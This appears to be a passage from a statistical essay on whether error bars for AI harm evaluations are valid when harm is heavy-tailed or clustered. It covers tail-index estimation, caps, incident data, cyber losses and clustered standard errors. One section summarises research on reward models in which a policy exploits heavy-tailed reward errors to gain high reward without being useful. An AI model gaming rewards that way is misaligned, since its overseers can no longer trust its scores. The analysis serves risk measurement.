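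Wang also tested whether errors on easy questions could predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models, and only four were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count. Wang found that hard questions raised the rate of errors at every level of severity but left the slope about the same. A slope from a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the amount of severe harm in use, where requests can be harder. The study also measures factual errors, not harm. An invented court case does little damage if nobody relies on it, and the scale doesn't cover actions such as deleting a database.

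### The objection that real harm is finite

An obvious objection to infinite variance is that the world contains a finite number of people and a finite amount of wealth. No interaction can do unlimited harm, so the variance of harm is finite and the central limit theorem applies. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, accept the premise and list similar limits in other fields. A war can't kill more people than exist, and a company can't lose more than its capitalization.

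Chen and Wang (2024) reply in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that models with infinite moments often fit real data better. A cap on harm does make the sample average and variance converge eventually, but the reliability of an error bar depends on how much data that takes.

Suppose the Pareto distribution from earlier, with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, is capped at 1,000,000, so that any larger harm counts as exactly 1,000,000. The chance that an interaction reaches the cap is 1,000,000^(−1.5), or one in a billion. In an evaluation of 10,000 interactions, the chance that any of them reaches it is about one in 100,000. In all other evaluations, the cap changes none of the scores, so the average and the error bar stay the same. The cap also lowers mean harm only from 3 to 2.998. Coverage therefore still can't be much above 80%.

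The true variance is now finite, at about 3,990. But a typical sample of 10,000 interactions has a variance of about 53, and a typical sample of a million has one of about 288. The evaluators' data therefore greatly underestimate the true variance, as they did with the one-in-a-million failure. Even with 100 million interactions, there is only about a 10% chance that any harm reaches the cap. The sample has to approach a billion before the cap makes much difference, and the Berry–Esseen bound falls to 0.05 only at about 5.5 billion.

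Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, proved a general version of this for tail indices below 2. They let the cap rise with the sample size n and consider n × P(H > cap), the expected number of harms whose uncapped severity would exceed the cap. If this number shrinks to zero, total harm has the same limiting distribution as if there were no cap. If it grows without limit, total harm approaches a normal distribution. So whether a capped tail behaves like a heavy one depends on both the cap and the sample size.

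The next table gives the corresponding figures for other tail indices, with the same minimum of 1 and cap of 1,000,000.

| Tail index | Interactions needed to expect one harm at the cap | Mean harm without the cap | Mean harm with the cap | Standard deviation with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63,000 | infinite | 75 | 5,100 |
| 1.1 | 4 million | 11 | 8.5 | 750 |
| 1.5 | 1 billion | 3 | 3.0 | 63 |
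| 1.9 | 250 billion | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 |

The objection is strongest for the heaviest tails, because they reach the cap after the fewest interactions. At a tail index of 0.8, evaluators with about 6.3 million interactions can expect a hundred harms at the cap, and their error bar should be roughly valid. That is a lot of data for a test, but not for the logs of a widely used product.

When the index is below 1, however, the cap largely determines mean harm. At an index of 0.8, raising the cap from a million to a billion increases the mean from 75 to about 310. With the cap at a million, the mean drops from 75 to 59 if larger harms can't happen at all, instead of counting as a million. Taleb and Cirillo propose a smoother method, which stretches the severity scale so that the cap moves to infinity, fits a power law to the stretched data, and converts the result back. In this example, it gives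 a mean of about 69. Chen and Wang warn that results from models with imposed limits can vary or even mislead.

The cap can also be hard to locate. Earthquakes must have one, since an unlimited power law would imply infinite energy. Corral and Serra looked for the magnitude at which the law starts to break down, using more than 7,500 earthquakes from 35 years of worldwide records. In one of their models, the estimate ranges from 8.6 to 10.2, a 250-fold range in seismic moment. If harm had a tail index of 1.5 and evaluators were equally unsure of its cap, their estimate of the variance would be uncertain by a factor of about 16. The obvious caps on AI harm are also very high. If the smallest harm is one injured person and the largest is eight billion, evaluators would need about 700 trillion interactions to expect one case at the cap, given the same tail index.

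The objection is still right that infinite variance is a feature only of the model, and that enough data would make the error bar valid. A known cap also allows the Hoeffding interval, but with a cap of 1,000,000 the interval is as uselessly wide here as it was for the one-in-a-million agent.

Low caps are much more useful, and developers can sometimes create them. Suppose the losses from an agent that issues refunds have a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of $1, and the developer's payment system pays only $20 of any larger refund. A test with 10,000 losses would then contain about 110 at the cap, and the average would be close to normally distributed. But the cap has to cover every way the agent can do harm. A $20 cap on refunds doesn't limit the damage if the agent can also leak customers' data.

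## How heavy the tails of AI harm are

Unless harm is capped at a low level, whether the error bar is valid depends largely on the tail index. Estimating this index takes a far larger number of severe failures than most evaluations contain. Published estimates cover classifier scores, reward models and cyber losses, but not the harm done in a single AI interaction.

### Hill's estimator and the generalized Pareto fit

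Both standard estimators use only the exceedances, the k scores above a high threshold u. Hill's estimator, from 1975, assumes that severity follows an exact power law above u. The logarithm of H/u then has an exponential distribution whose mean is xi, or 1/alpha, so the average logarithm estimates xi:

ξ̂ = (1/k) × Σ log(Hⱼ/u)

α̂ = 1/ξ̂

For example, if the threshold is 100 and the exceedances are 120, 200 and 900, the natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.18, 0.69 and 2.20. Their average is 1.02, so the estimated tail index is 1/1.02, or 0.98.

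The other method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold:

P(H − u > y | H > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justified the method by proving that if the distribution of excesses settles into any shape as the threshold rises, that shape is a generalized Pareto. Researchers usually choose ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The fitted ξ can be zero or negative, unlike Hill's estimate, which is always positive.

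Both methods require a choice of threshold. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a low threshold provides more exceedances, but the generalized Pareto may not yet describe them well. A common approach with Hill's estimator is to plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch. In Chen and Wang's example of the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the plot is flat from about the top 5% of fires upwards, and the tail index is about 0.85. They also mention a plot for AT&T's stock that has no flat stretch. A rough alternative is to use the top 1% to 5% of the data.

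A distribution without a power-law tail can easily look like it has one. In the lognormal from earlier, the logarithm of severity has a standard deviation of 2 and every moment is finite. Yet in a very large sample from it, Hill's estimator gives a tail index of about 1.2 for the top 5%, 1.5 for the top 1% and 1.8 for the top 0.1%. With 200 exceedances from the top 5%, evaluators would estimate xi at about 0.84 with a standard error of 0.06, and would wrongly conclude that the variance is infinite. The generalized Pareto fit has much the same problem, because its xi also approaches zero only slowly as the threshold rises.

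Different estimators can also give different tail indices for the same data. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, estimated the tail index of the economic damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide to test whether the expected damage is finite. They used 100,000 simulated values from each of three climate models. For one model and one set of assumptions, maximum likelihood gave an index of 3.5, which implies a finite variance, while an estimator based on quantiles gave 1.4, which implies an infinite variance. In another run of that model, the index was below 1 in the extreme tail but between 1 and 2 when they included more than the top 0.5% of values.

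### How many exceedances it takes

In large samples, the generalized Pareto estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. Zhou uses this result to calculate how much data is needed to compare tails. The same calculation shows how hard it is to establish that the variance is finite.

Suppose the true xi is 0.4, which is a tail index of 2.5. Evaluators want an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 0.5, the boundary at which the variance becomes infinite, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The gap of 0.1 then has to be at least 2.80 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the test and 0.84 from the 80% requirement. Using the standard error at the boundary, 1.5/√k, gives

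k = (2.80 × 1.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,760

If the threshold is the 95th percentile, getting 1,760 exceedances requires about 35,000 scores. If only 1% of interactions cause any harm and the threshold is the 95th percentile of those, it requires about 3.5 million interactions. The customer-service example had 50 harmful interactions. Even if all 50 counted as exceedances, a shape parameter estimate of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8, which includes both an exponential tail and a tail index of 1.3.

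Comparing two systems takes more data because both estimates are uncertain. If xi is around 0.45 for both, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 3,300 exceedances from each.

Hill's estimator seems to need far less data because it assumes an exact power law. With k exceedances, its standard error is ξ/√k, so the first calculation gives about 200 exceedances instead of 1,760. The lognormal example shows how misleading the power-law assumption can be.

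### Zhou's test on toxicity scores

Zhou asked whether language models with similar average harm can differ in the shape of their tails. The study used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. The classifier Detoxify then estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

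Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models had to pass:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal. The 95% interval for the difference has to lie within 0.10 of zero on the logit scale, which is explained below.
2. Their tail averages, taken over the worst tenth of completions, are practically equal, with a tolerance of 0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test (Anderson–Darling) does not reject the generalized Pareto for either model.
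5. Each estimate of xi changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentile points.

For a pair that passed, Zhou would report a difference in tail shape only if the intervals for xi did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

A pilot shows why the third check matters. Zhou gave Qwen 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to its internal representation of the input. The noise appeared to raise xi from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But each estimate came from only 100 exceedances. By the formula above, the difference of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

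The full runs still suggested very heavy tails. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, xi ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 across the four models. A value above 1 means an infinite mean, which is impossible for a probability. The fourth check showed that the problem was a poor generalized Pareto fit for three of the four models. Mistral-Nemo's highest scores were clustered near the maximum of 1, and moving the threshold to the 99th percentile changed its estimate from 1.21 to −1.01.

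To remove the ceiling, Zhou converted each probability s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Above the 99th percentile of the logits, the generalized Pareto fitted all four models, with xi between −0.18 and 0.00. Zhou concludes that the tails are light and that the earlier result was an artifact of the ceiling.

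Zhou then compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks and met both criteria for a difference, with a gap of 0.139. No other pair passed, and this pair passed at no other threshold, so a researcher who looked only at the 97th percentile could have reported a difference that the other thresholds don't support. Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17 across thresholds, which is larger than the gap, and the pair failed the fifth check.

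The negative result is weaker than it may look. Only one pair of models had averages close enough to be worth comparing at the 99th percentile, and its gap of 0.095 was just under the 0.10 minimum. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, Zhou's criteria detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The 99th percentile leaves only about 300 exceedances per model, which is fewer than the third check requires. Zhou also chose that threshold as the main one after seeing the data. Zhou interprets the result as finding no difference above the minimum, which doesn't mean that none exists.

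Zhou also tried a second scorer with no ceiling, which measured how improbable each completion was under another language model. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit these scores for any of the models at any of three thresholds. Many of the most extreme completions were fragments of code, website boilerplate or odd formatting, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text. A score can therefore have no ceiling and still be unsuitable for tail estimation.

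### From logits to harm

A light tail in logits does not imply a light tail in harm. Suppose each extra point of logit multiplies harm by e^c, for some positive c. By the earlier conversion from severity scores to harm, the tail of harm then depends on xi for the logits:

- If xi is negative, the logits have an upper limit, so harm has one too.
- If xi is zero, harm has a power-law tail with index 1/(cσ), where σ is the scale of the logit tail.
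- If xi is positive, mean harm is infinite for every positive c.

Qwen's 95% interval for xi ran from −0.13 to 0.11, so xi could be negative, zero or positive. The conversion to logits also helps explain the heavy tails in the original probabilities. For small probabilities, the logit is almost the same as the logarithm of the probability, so an exponential tail in logits looks like a power law in probabilities until the probabilities get close to 1.

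Toxicity is also a poor measure of harm. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to a murder threat in a piece of fiction, a rant about a losing football team and a quoted argument between passengers. None of these completions did much damage, and one that did would not score higher.

### Reward models in 2024

An earlier attempt to measure tails in language models concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the scores, developers usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. The model can then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before. The paper uses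 the broader definition of "heavy-tailed", which includes the lognormal.

Two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the Hill plot was around 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere. If we read 0.20 as xi, the tail index is 5, so the variance and fourth moment are finite. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards also found no extreme rewards.

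Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails, but warned that future reward models might be different. A reward is a model's rating of an answer, and these results for two small models from several years ago provide little evidence about harm today. Their discussion of clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range, is more relevant. They point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. A capped severity score similarly omits how far a harm exceeds the cap.

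### Incident databases

Records of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scores, but they don't count harmless interactions. If a share q of interactions cause incidents, the chance that an interaction does harm above h is q times the chance that an incident does, so changing q changes the constant in the power law but not the tail index, alpha. Mean harm per interaction does depend on q, so evaluators can't calculate it from a list of incidents alone.

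Missing incidents can distort estimates of alpha. Suppose the true alpha is 2.5, and the chance that an incident is reported rises in proportion to its severity. Reported incidents then have an apparent alpha of 1.5, which wrongly suggests infinite variance. The distortion stops at the severity where nearly every incident is reported, because the chance can't exceed 100%. The tail above that point is unbiased, but it may contain very few cases.

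Reporting is far from complete. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, covers alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that databases like this contain only what someone has made public or chosen to submit, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls the underreporting of AI harms systemic. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and calls such figures "severe underestimates".

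Few incident records include the amount of harm done. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses 1,901 incidents, but its codebook covers only the type of risk, the AI system, the kind of impact and the organizations involved. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does rate severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes an export of 1,498 incidents from the tracker, each rated on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to damage to democracy. The ratings are ordered categories, so estimating a tail index from them would require knowing how much worse each category is than the one below, as with ERRORQUAKE's scores. Giudici and colleagues also warn that severity information in such databases is often noisy or missing.

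Some areas also have hardly any severe cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents rate as negligible or minor, and only three incidents as substantial. Its ratings come from a database field on national-security impact, which the paper describes as a weak measure of severity. Three cases would be too few to estimate a tail index even with perfect ratings.

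Publicity can affect both whether an incident is recorded and how severe it seems. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported failures of chatbots and similar applications, and graded the damage to the company that deployed each one. Negative coverage in major international media counted as high severity, and coverage in local media as medium. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. In one of them, an error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That figure would dominate any average of the losses, but it is not clear that a fall in share prices after a botched advertisement should count as harm done by an interaction.

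*RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2.53. By the usual convention, this exponent describes the probability density, so the tail index is one less, 1.53, and the variance is infinite. If the exponent instead describes the chance of exceeding a given number of reports, the tail index is 2.53 and the variance is finite. In either case, the number of reports doesn't measure harm, because a funny mistake by a chatbot can attract more coverage than a serious one inside a company.

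### Expert forecasts and insurers' worries

Experts assign substantial probabilities to extreme harm from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic measures, the average was still at least 5% for all 24 risks.

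These probabilities imply that catastrophes account for most of the expected harm. In MIT FutureTech's definitions, the level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion. If we treat every outcome as a financial loss, a 21.5% chance of at least $100 billion contributes at least $21.5 billion to the expected loss. The lower levels together contribute at most $7.9 billion, so catastrophes would make up at least 73% of the total.

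But the experts were estimating the total harm from a whole category of risk over five years, which could come from billions of interactions or from one, so their answers can't be converted into a tail index for severity per interaction. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Different experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind, since the catastrophic level also includes outcomes such as the global collapse of democracy.

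Insurers have a financial reason to study the tail, but they have little data on AI either. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails". They contrast an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false statements by Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They also cite recent lawsuits over deaths. They forecast that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control the worst cases.

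A rising record loss is weak evidence of a change in the tail, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even when the tail stays the same. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, which is about a fourfold increase. That would multiply the typical largest loss by about 2.5 if the tail index stayed at 1.5. Their examples go from a refund to tens of millions of dollars, a much larger increase, so they may reflect a real change in the tail. But they are a few prominent cases, and the amount claimed in a lawsuit is not a measured loss.

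Their data also show that incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years, as usage grew by about 350% a year. They consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. Mean harm per unit of usage could still have risen if the average incident became more than five times as severe, and incident counts don't measure severity.

Other work on insurance has had to take its extreme losses from elsewhere. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases the upper end of its financial losses on the more than $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost through erroneous automated orders, before today's AI agents existed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an AI model that many companies rely on. It describes the historical failure rates as sparse and the maximum loss as unbounded "in the limit", because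 the number of affected companies keeps growing. That maximum refers to the combined loss across many users, which can be enormous even if no single interaction does much harm.

### Cyber losses

Cyber losses are the closest case to AI harm for which researchers have good measurements in money. Like the harm an AI agent can do, they involve stolen data, deleted files and interrupted businesses. The studies that Chen and Wang cite put the tail index of cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analyses losses reported in cybercrime complaints and finds a less extreme tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study more than 150 incidents that each affected several organizations. They found that incidents become five to seven times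 rarer with each tenfold increase in size, which gives a tail index of about 0.70 to 0.85 (log₁₀ 5 to log₁₀ 7).

| Source | What it measures | Tail index | Implied moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies cited by Chen and Wang | cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | infinite mean |
| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | losses in cybercrime complaints | 1.17 to 1.24 | finite mean, infinite variance |
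| Henderson and colleagues | number of organizations affected per incident | 0.70 to 0.85 | infinite mean |

All these estimates imply an infinite variance, but they are less certain than the table may suggest. The complaints study had few cases with a known loss and does not present its results as definitive. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated tails for different types of cyber incident between 2008 and 2020. Some estimates were consistent with an infinite mean, but the estimates varied widely between types of incident and between companies.

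Henderson and colleagues counted victims because insurance claims don't show the full loss. A policy pays nothing below its deductible and nothing extra above its limit. To check this substitute, they looked at the four incidents in the period with known losses of about a billion dollars or more. After an adjustment for the number of claims each year, all four were among the ten incidents with the most victims. They assume losses can vary tenfold between incidents with the same number of victims. Random variation of that size would leave the tail index unchanged. But if the loss per victim tends to be smaller in larger incidents, the index for losses is higher than the one for victims. Their test shows only that a power law is plausible, and other distributions may fit as well.

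Data breaches are an example of this ambiguity. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) measures each hack by how many people's records it exposed. A lognormal and a power law with an upper limit both fit the largest breaches well, and we can't distinguish between them with this data. The variance is finite under either distribution, but an error bar can still be unreliable at ordinary sample sizes, as the capped Pareto and lognormal examples showed.

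The same difficulty affects other kinds of loss. Chen and Wang cite tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, in eight lines of business. Six of the eight indices are below 1, but only two significantly so. Their survey collects examples of infinite-mean models, so it contains few lighter tails. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset came from an infinite-mean process.

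A single entry in cyber data can also be an attack that lasted for months or a faulty update that reached thousands of companies, whereas H is the harm from one interaction. If an AI model makes the same small mistake for thousands of customers, the total loss can have a heavy tail even though severity per interaction does not. Cyber attackers also choose their targets, while an ordinary customer-service agent serves whoever contacts it.

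### Is AI harm heavy-tailed?

The case for heavy tails rests mostly on analogy with other losses. Agents increasingly work with the databases, payment systems and software whose failures already produce very uneven losses. Differences in company size are also a plausible cause. Company sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1, according to Chen and Wang. If an agent is equally likely to work at any company, and a severe failure destroys a fixed share of that company's value, severity would also have an index of about 1, even if the agent made exactly the same mistake everywhere.

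This is arguably not established, because none of these studies measured the tail of harm per AI interaction. The incident records are incomplete and rarely give amounts, the survey reports beliefs about total harm, and the cyber data mix individual mistakes with widespread attacks. Companies can also prevent the largest losses by limiting what an agent can access or spend. In the mechanism above, a company that keeps backups and requires approval for large payments would lose much less than a fixed share of its value.

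I would therefore not assign AI harm a tail index. For agents with broad access, infinite variance is plausible enough that evaluators shouldn't assume it away. It is much less of a concern for agents with strict, enforced limits on every kind of damage. The lack of proof that the variance is infinite doesn't justify using the standard error bar. That would take evidence that the variance is finite and that the sample is large enough to estimate it, and neither the toxicity scores nor the reward models provide that evidence for harm.

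Better data could narrow the range. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on incidents involving their own systems. To estimate the tail index, they would need to record which interactions caused each failure and the full loss in dollars or another natural unit, including small losses that nobody reports publicly. Even then, distinguishing a tail index of 2.5 from 2 would take around 1,760 losses above the threshold, so most companies would have to pool their records.

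## When one cause harms many interactions

The error bar's fourth premise, that interactions are independent, often fails for real harms. If an agent misreads a certain date format, it will get every invoice in that format wrong. An attacker who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot leak data can send it a thousand times, and a faulty update affects every conversation until the developer withdraws it. If a log contains 500 harmful interactions from one such flaw, those 500 interactions count as only one independent cause of harm.

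The rule that variances add relies on the cross products YᵢYⱼ having an expected value of zero, but a shared cause usually makes that value positive. In the extreme case, each score appears m times. This multiplies T by m but the square function V by only √m, so no constant in the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality works for every m. With ten copies of each score, the error bar is about 3.2 times too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the mean only 46% of the time, even if the average is normally distributed.

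### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences for questions that come in related groups, or clusters. It allows any correlation within a cluster but assumes that the clusters are independent of one another:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (Hᵢ − H̄)(Hⱼ − H̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different interactions in the same cluster. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

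Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks the same math questions in ten languages. The last two columns of the table follow from Miller's ratios if the clustered standard error is correct and the average is approximately normally distributed.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
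|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 93% |

Miller concludes that the published intervals for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow.

For clusters of equal size m, the squared ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores in the same cluster. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, so its ratio is small. A flaw in a deployed agent can affect far more interactions. With 1,000 interactions per cluster, a correlation of 0.1 makes the ordinary standard error too small by a factor of about ten.

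The clustered standard error is also almost exactly a square function divided by n. To get this square function, we add up the centred scores in each cluster, square the totals, sum the squares and take the square root. The Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality therefore still applies, with cluster totals in place of individual scores. But the other premises now have to hold for cluster totals too, and the relevant sample size is the number of clusters.

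Evaluators also have to know which interactions belong in the same cluster. Benchmark designers know which passage each question is about, but a company may not know that 40 accounts belong to one attacker. If it treats each account as its own cluster, the formula leaves out the cross products between accounts.

Putting everything into one cluster doesn't help either. The deviations from the sample average add up to zero, so the formula gives S/n, which is smaller than the ordinary S/√n. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) cites a proof by Kojevnikov and Song that no method can consistently estimate the variance from a single large cluster.

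### How uneven clusters create heavy tails

A cluster total can have infinite variance even if every score is 0 or 1. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, prove this by treating the cluster size N as random. The square of a cluster's total is the sum of N squares and N(N − 1) cross products. If the scores have bounded second moments and the covariance of every pair is above some positive minimum, the expected square grows like N². The total then has finite variance exactly when N does. Without correlation, the expected square would grow only like N, and a finite average cluster size would be enough for finite variance.

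Suppose a company reviews 10 million interactions and scores each one 1 if it was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The harm comes from about 10,000 independent causes. The number of interactions each cause affects follows the Pareto distribution from earlier, with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5 (ignoring rounding to whole numbers). The average cause affects three interactions, so the expected total is about 30,000 harmful interactions. Each affected interaction does the same harm, so the harm per cause also has a tail index of 1.5, and its variance is infinite.

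The ordinary formula gives a standard error of about 173 for the total number of harmful interactions. The clustered formula typically gives about 1,000, nearly six times as large. In a log 100 times longer, with 100 times as many causes, the ratio typically rises to about 13. It would keep growing with more data, whereas with a finite variance it would approach a fixed value.

The clustered interval is much better than the ordinary one, but it still misses the true value too often. In about 37% of such logs, no cause affects more than 464 interactions, the typical size of the largest cluster. In these logs, the expected total is about 28,600 and the clustered standard error is about 785, so the 95% interval typically ends at about 30,150, barely above the true value of 30,000. If the total is slightly lower or the interval slightly narrower, the whole interval falls below the true value.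 The same one-sided error occurs with Pareto severities.

A cap on the harm from each interaction doesn't cap the total harm from one cause. With the $20 limit on refunds from the earlier example, an attacker could still collect 50,000 refunds and cost the company $1 million. To make the tail light again, the developer would have to limit the loss per cause, perhaps by pausing refunds after an unusual number of similar claims.

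Chiang and colleagues prove that the clustered t-statistic does not approach the normal distribution when cluster totals have a tail index between 1 and 2. They calculate that a test at the 5% level, which uses the same 1.96 as the error bar, rejects the true value 5.3% of the time at an index of 1.75, 8.7% at 1.5 and 25.0% at 1.25. These rates assume cluster totals with extreme values on both sides of the mean. Harm has extreme values only above the mean, and in the earlier Pareto example with an index of 1.5, about 18% of intervals were too low to include the true mean.

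Clustering changes only how researchers estimate the variance, so choosing different clusters doesn't make an infinite variance finite, as *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) explains for trade data.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, also warns that results tend to be unreliable when a few clusters are unusually large. But it adds that cluster sizes can be more uneven when correlation within clusters is stronger, which seems to contradict Sasaki and Wang. Correlation has this effect because it increases the overall variation, and the largest cluster matters relative to that variation. This doesn't help when cluster sizes follow a power law with an index below 2, because the largest cluster still accounts for a substantial share of the variation however many clusters there are.

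Very uneven clusters seem to be common in economics. Chiang and colleagues tested 31 articles from two leading journals and rejected the condition for a normal limit in 24 of them. An article counted if the test rejected the condition for any of its regressions, so 24 probably overstates the problem. For AI harm, nobody seems to have measured how many interactions a typical cause affects. The nearest evidence is Henderson and colleagues' count of organizations per cyber incident, which is effectively a distribution of cluster sizes. That distribution's tail index was below 1, so the average cluster size would be infinite.

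Researchers can reduce the influence of large clusters, but this may change what they are estimating. Chiang and colleagues suggest weighting each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size, which restores the normal limit under mild conditions. They also discuss keeping only a fixed number of observations from each large cluster, but warn that this can cause bias if outcomes depend on cluster size. Harm probably does depend on cluster size. Suppose one attacker causes 9,000 harmful interactions and 1,000 other users have one harmless interaction each. Harm occurs in 90% of interactions, but weighting by inverse cluster size lowers the average to about 0.1%.

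### Clustered tests in simulations

Müller tested the usual clustered method in regressions, which estimate how strongly one variable depends on another. In the first simulation, every cluster had ten observations and its own random effect. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level rejected the true value.

| Distribution of the cluster effects | 50 clusters | 100 clusters | 500 clusters |
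|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Lognormal | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Pareto, xi = 0.4 | 10.9% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% lognormal | 12.3% | 11.8% | 8.8% |

Although 500 clusters contain 5,000 observations, the error rate for Pareto effects is close to the 7.9% that Müller found with 500 independent scores. Two common refinements barely helped. With 50 clusters and Pareto effects, a small-sample correction gave an error rate of 10.7% and a bootstrap designed for clusters gave 11.0%.

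Those clusters were all the same size, so the errors came from heavy-tailed effects. Müller's second simulation used uneven clusters from real wage data on 145,838 American workers in 308 metropolitan areas. Each area had between 42 and 6,163 workers. None of the variables had heavy tails, and the population was finite, so every variance was finite. Müller drew samples of 50, 100 or 200 areas and did this for 200 different regressions. No method, including Müller's own test, stayed close to the stated error rate throughout, though Müller's test did substantially better than the others. Müller attributes the failures partly to the uneven cluster sizes and partly to heavy tails in quantities that the regression derives from the variables, such as the regression errors.

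Chiang and colleagues isolate the effect of cluster size more clearly. They simulated 50 clusters with normally distributed errors and power-law sizes, and tested the effect of a treatment that only ten clusters received. A nominal 5% test rejected the true value 9.5% of the time when the sizes had a tail index of 4, 14.1% at 2 and 27.2% at 1. The small number of treated clusters may explain part of the excess over 5% at an index of 4, but the further increases at 2 and 1 come from the sizes.

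### Burkholder's inequality

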